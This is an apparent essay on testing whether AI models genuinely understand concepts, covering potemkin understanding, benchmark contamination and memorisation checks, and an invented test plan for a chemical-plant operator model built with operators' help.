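*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines the opposite error, crediting a model with an understanding it lacks. Exams can be short because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few questions are enough to find it.

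Let an interpretation f of a concept sort every possible example into valid and invalid, and let f* be the correct interpretation. If F is the set of interpretations that people actually have, Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions S a keystone set when, for every f in F,

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

A person who answers the questions in S correctly must therefore have the right interpretation. A model may not, because an interpretation outside F could also give the right answers on S. This is called potemkin understanding, after Potemkin's fake villages.

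To measure it, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They also asked the models to use each concept by classifying examples, writing an example that met given constraints, and editing a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. Domain experts and the researchers labelled most of the cases. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

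| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify examples | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification figure is twice the error rate, so that guessing would score 1. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. But the post overcorrects by halving all three rates, since the paper doubled only the classification scores.

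The post also makes a more serious objection, that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. No people took the test, so nobody knows how often someone who can define these concepts would fail to apply them. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. The post also expresses doubt that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time, but that is only a guess.

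The experiment also counts each failure to use a concept as a failure to understand it, the inference Firestone warns against. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, wrote lines that broke it, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme. It may have understood rhyme and needed a chance to revise.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or non-example of a concept, then judge it in a separate query. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, but the rate was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. In another test, the models wrote questions, answered them and graded the answers, and about 31% of the grades were not what they should have been. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a confused model may also approve its own wrong answers. But a model that understands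 a concept can still slip when it answers or grades, so the true rate of misunderstanding could be lower.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of skilled candidates and 5% of unskilled ones pass a licensing exam for plant operators. If a candidate is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled before the exam, the odds that one who passes is skilled are 18 to 1. Now suppose that 90% of skilled models pass, but so do 60% of imitating models, because the textbooks they trained on contain most of the answers. With the same even prior odds, the odds that a model that passes is skilled are only 1.5 to 1.

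### When the model has seen the test

Published tests can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark paper, notes that researchers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but can't undo it.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much contamination can raise scores by training two copies of a small model. One copy was trained on 15,000 ordinary examples, and the other on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of six whole benchmarks. The first copy averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks and the second 53.3%. A model can therefore have trained on every question and still score far below 100%, so a mediocre score isn't evidence that a test is uncontaminated.

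*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which have had only the first stage of training, reproduce complete benchmark questions and answers that aren't in their input. It also cites a study by Lo and Lo, who slightly changed 89 familiar programming tasks and found that scores fell by 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points. The drops suggest that developers had tuned their models to the original tasks, unless the changes also made the tasks harder.

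Developers can also train a model on altered cases, as researchers did to teach a robot model to cope with a moved camera. Those cases then no longer test how the model handles unfamiliar conditions.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, studied these problems in medicine. They gave 14 models 3,076 questions from four public benchmarks. For 12 of the models, they also removed the answer options from the 2,576 questions whose answers weren't yes, no or maybe. Average accuracy on these questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

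If the models chose the right option whenever they could have produced the answer unaided, they also chose correctly on 64% of the remaining questions. Blind guessing among four options would have got 25% of those right, so the models must often have recognised the right answer or ruled out wrong ones. Doctors probably benefit from the options too, but none took the open version. Some questions also make little sense without options, such as one that asks for "the true statement" about a type of molar.

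This drop doesn't show that the models had memorised the questions, so Nananukul and Kejriwal also showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best models managed this for about a quarter of the questions and the weakest for 9%. On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others.

The link between reconstructing a question and answering it probably exists because some questions are easier both to reconstruct and to answer. The study's own checks point to this explanation rather than memorisation. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 review 120 successful reconstructions in two separate runs. In both runs, it judged that 107 could be inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and it found none that contained a distinctive detail of the original. In another check, the models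 received the first half of a question, and telling them which benchmark it came from didn't help them complete it. The link also disappeared when the researchers compared different models on the same question. The study found no sign of word-for-word memorisation, although training on paraphrases could still have raised the scores.

### What new questions can repair

A model can't have memorised a case written after its training ended. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on cases published after their training cutoff, or after their release if the cutoff was unknown. In *LiveClin* (2026), GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on older cases and nearly 10 points less on newer ones.

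Contamination could explain these drops, but *LiveMedBench* also attributes them to outdated knowledge, since a model's training data can't include later changes in treatment. The newer cases may also have been harder. To separate these explanations, doctors could write new cases that require only old knowledge.

Testers can also keep their questions private. *M-GATE* publishes a leaderboard and a few sample questions but withholds the test itself, which makes its results harder to reproduce. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend combining a private set with new questions on a fixed schedule, and reporting separate scores for questions that appeared after a model's training.

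If contamination raises the imitators' pass rate from 30% to 85%, a pass raises the probability that a clone is competent from 50% to only 51%. Fresh questions can make a pass informative again by removing the memorised answers, but they don't remove shortcuts that still work. For example, if temperature still follows pressure in this month's plant logs, a clone that reads only temperature will also pass on questions drawn from those logs.

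### Tests that different shortcuts would fool

Tests that are combined should differ in which shortcuts could pass them. Suppose the engineer raises the pressure in three different vessels, and the clone opens the valve each time. A clone that responds only to the pressure alarm would pass all three tests, so the engineer has learned little more than she would from one. If she instead disconnects the alarm for the second test and holds the temperature steady for the third, an imitator would need a different shortcut to pass each test.

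Most sets of tests fall somewhere between fully independent and identical. Suppose an imitator has a 30% chance of passing the first test and, if it passes, a 60% chance of passing each of the next two. It then passes all three 10.8% of the time. A competent clone with an independent 90% chance of passing each test passes all three 72.9% of the time. Starting from even odds, three passes raise the odds that the clone is competent to 6.75 to 1, or a probability of 87%.

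The engineer can estimate these rates by building imitators. She could train 20 clones without the pressure gauge, so that each has to rely on something else, such as temperature, the alarm or the previous action. If six of the 20 pass a test, she estimates the imitators' pass rate at 30%. If the same six pass every test, she needs a test that they would fail. She can estimate a competent model's pass rate from how often practising operators pass.

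Twenty clones give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for six passes out of 20 runs from about 12% to 54%, so a pass could give odds anywhere between 1.7 to 1 and 7.6 to 1. These imitators also use only the shortcuts she thought of, and the real clone may have found another.

### A test plan for one plant

In this invented case, a chemical plant has trained a clone on five years of logs from eight operators, two of whom are about to retire. The clone controls a relief valve, a feed pump and the cooling water. The engineer starts with the steps that she needs in order to interpret the later ones.

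| Step | What the engineer does | What the operators supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the inputs | Gives operators the same logged readings as the clone | Their decisions, and anything they need that the log leaves out |
| 2. Held-out records | Scores the clone and simple blind baselines on months kept out of training | Signals that usually accompany the right action |
| 3. Single-fact changes | Changes pressure, temperature and alarms separately | The right action before and after each change |
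| 4. New conditions | Simulates whole shifts with other loads and starting points, including the clone's own mistakes | Their own runs of the same shifts |
| 5. Rule change | Lowers the permitted pressure, if the clone has an input for it | The right actions under the new limit, and trainees to take the same test |
| 6. Rare events | Sticks a gauge, stops a pump or cuts off the cooling | Events they have seen or fear, and when to call for help |
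| 7. Consistency and evidence | Compares different histories of the same state, and the effect of each reading | Pairs of histories that call for the same action, and their own decisions |
| 8. Final test | Runs sealed cases once, after all repairs | New cases from operators who took no part in the earlier steps |

The first step can save a lot of effort. If the operators can't make the right decision from the log either, perhaps because they also listen to the pump, the clone may be failing for lack of information. The plant would then have to add a microphone before it could fairly test this part of the skill.

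After a failure at any later step, the engineer checks the list of possible obstacles. If she has access to the network, she can use a probe and edits to find out whether the clone registered the relevant reading. If she repairs the fault by training the clone further, she needs new cases for the next test. For rare events, she also needs enough varied trials to support the failure rate she claims, since even 300 trials without a failure only put the upper bound on that rate at about 1%.

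Suppose the clone passes every test except the one with the stuck gauge, where it acts on the frozen reading. When the engineer supplies the true pressure, it opens the valve correctly. She could let it run the valve within the tested range while someone else checks the instruments, but she shouldn't average the failure into an overall score such as 94%.

### Writing the tests while operators are still practising

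Each of these tests needs someone who knows the right response to an altered case. The logs don't contain it, because the case never happened. A good simulator can settle some cases without an expert by showing whether the vessel bursts, but it can't show whether a doubtful reading justified shutting down the plant and losing a day's production.

The medical study had the same difficulty. All 12 models missed 107 of its questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same answer, which differed from the key's. The models could share a mistake, or the key could be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys and found problems with 65 of the 107. Nananukul and Kejriwal still don't count these as confirmed errors, because no clinicians had ruled on them. Many clinicians could do that, but a plant whose last operator has left may have nobody qualified to check its answer key.

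The operators should therefore write the cases while they still do the work. Two of them should answer each case separately, before seeing the clone's answer, and record their reasons and any other response they would accept. If they disagree, the engineer should keep both answers instead of forcing a single correct one. At ten minutes per answer, two answers to each of 400 cases take about 133 hours, or a little over three working weeks for one person.

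The plant should keep some of these cases sealed for later versions of the clone and open them in batches, because a case is no longer a fresh test once someone has used it to repair the clone. The answers can also go out of date. If the plant replaces a vessel with a stronger one, the right moment to open the valve may change. The operators' written reasons will help a later engineer work out which answers still apply.
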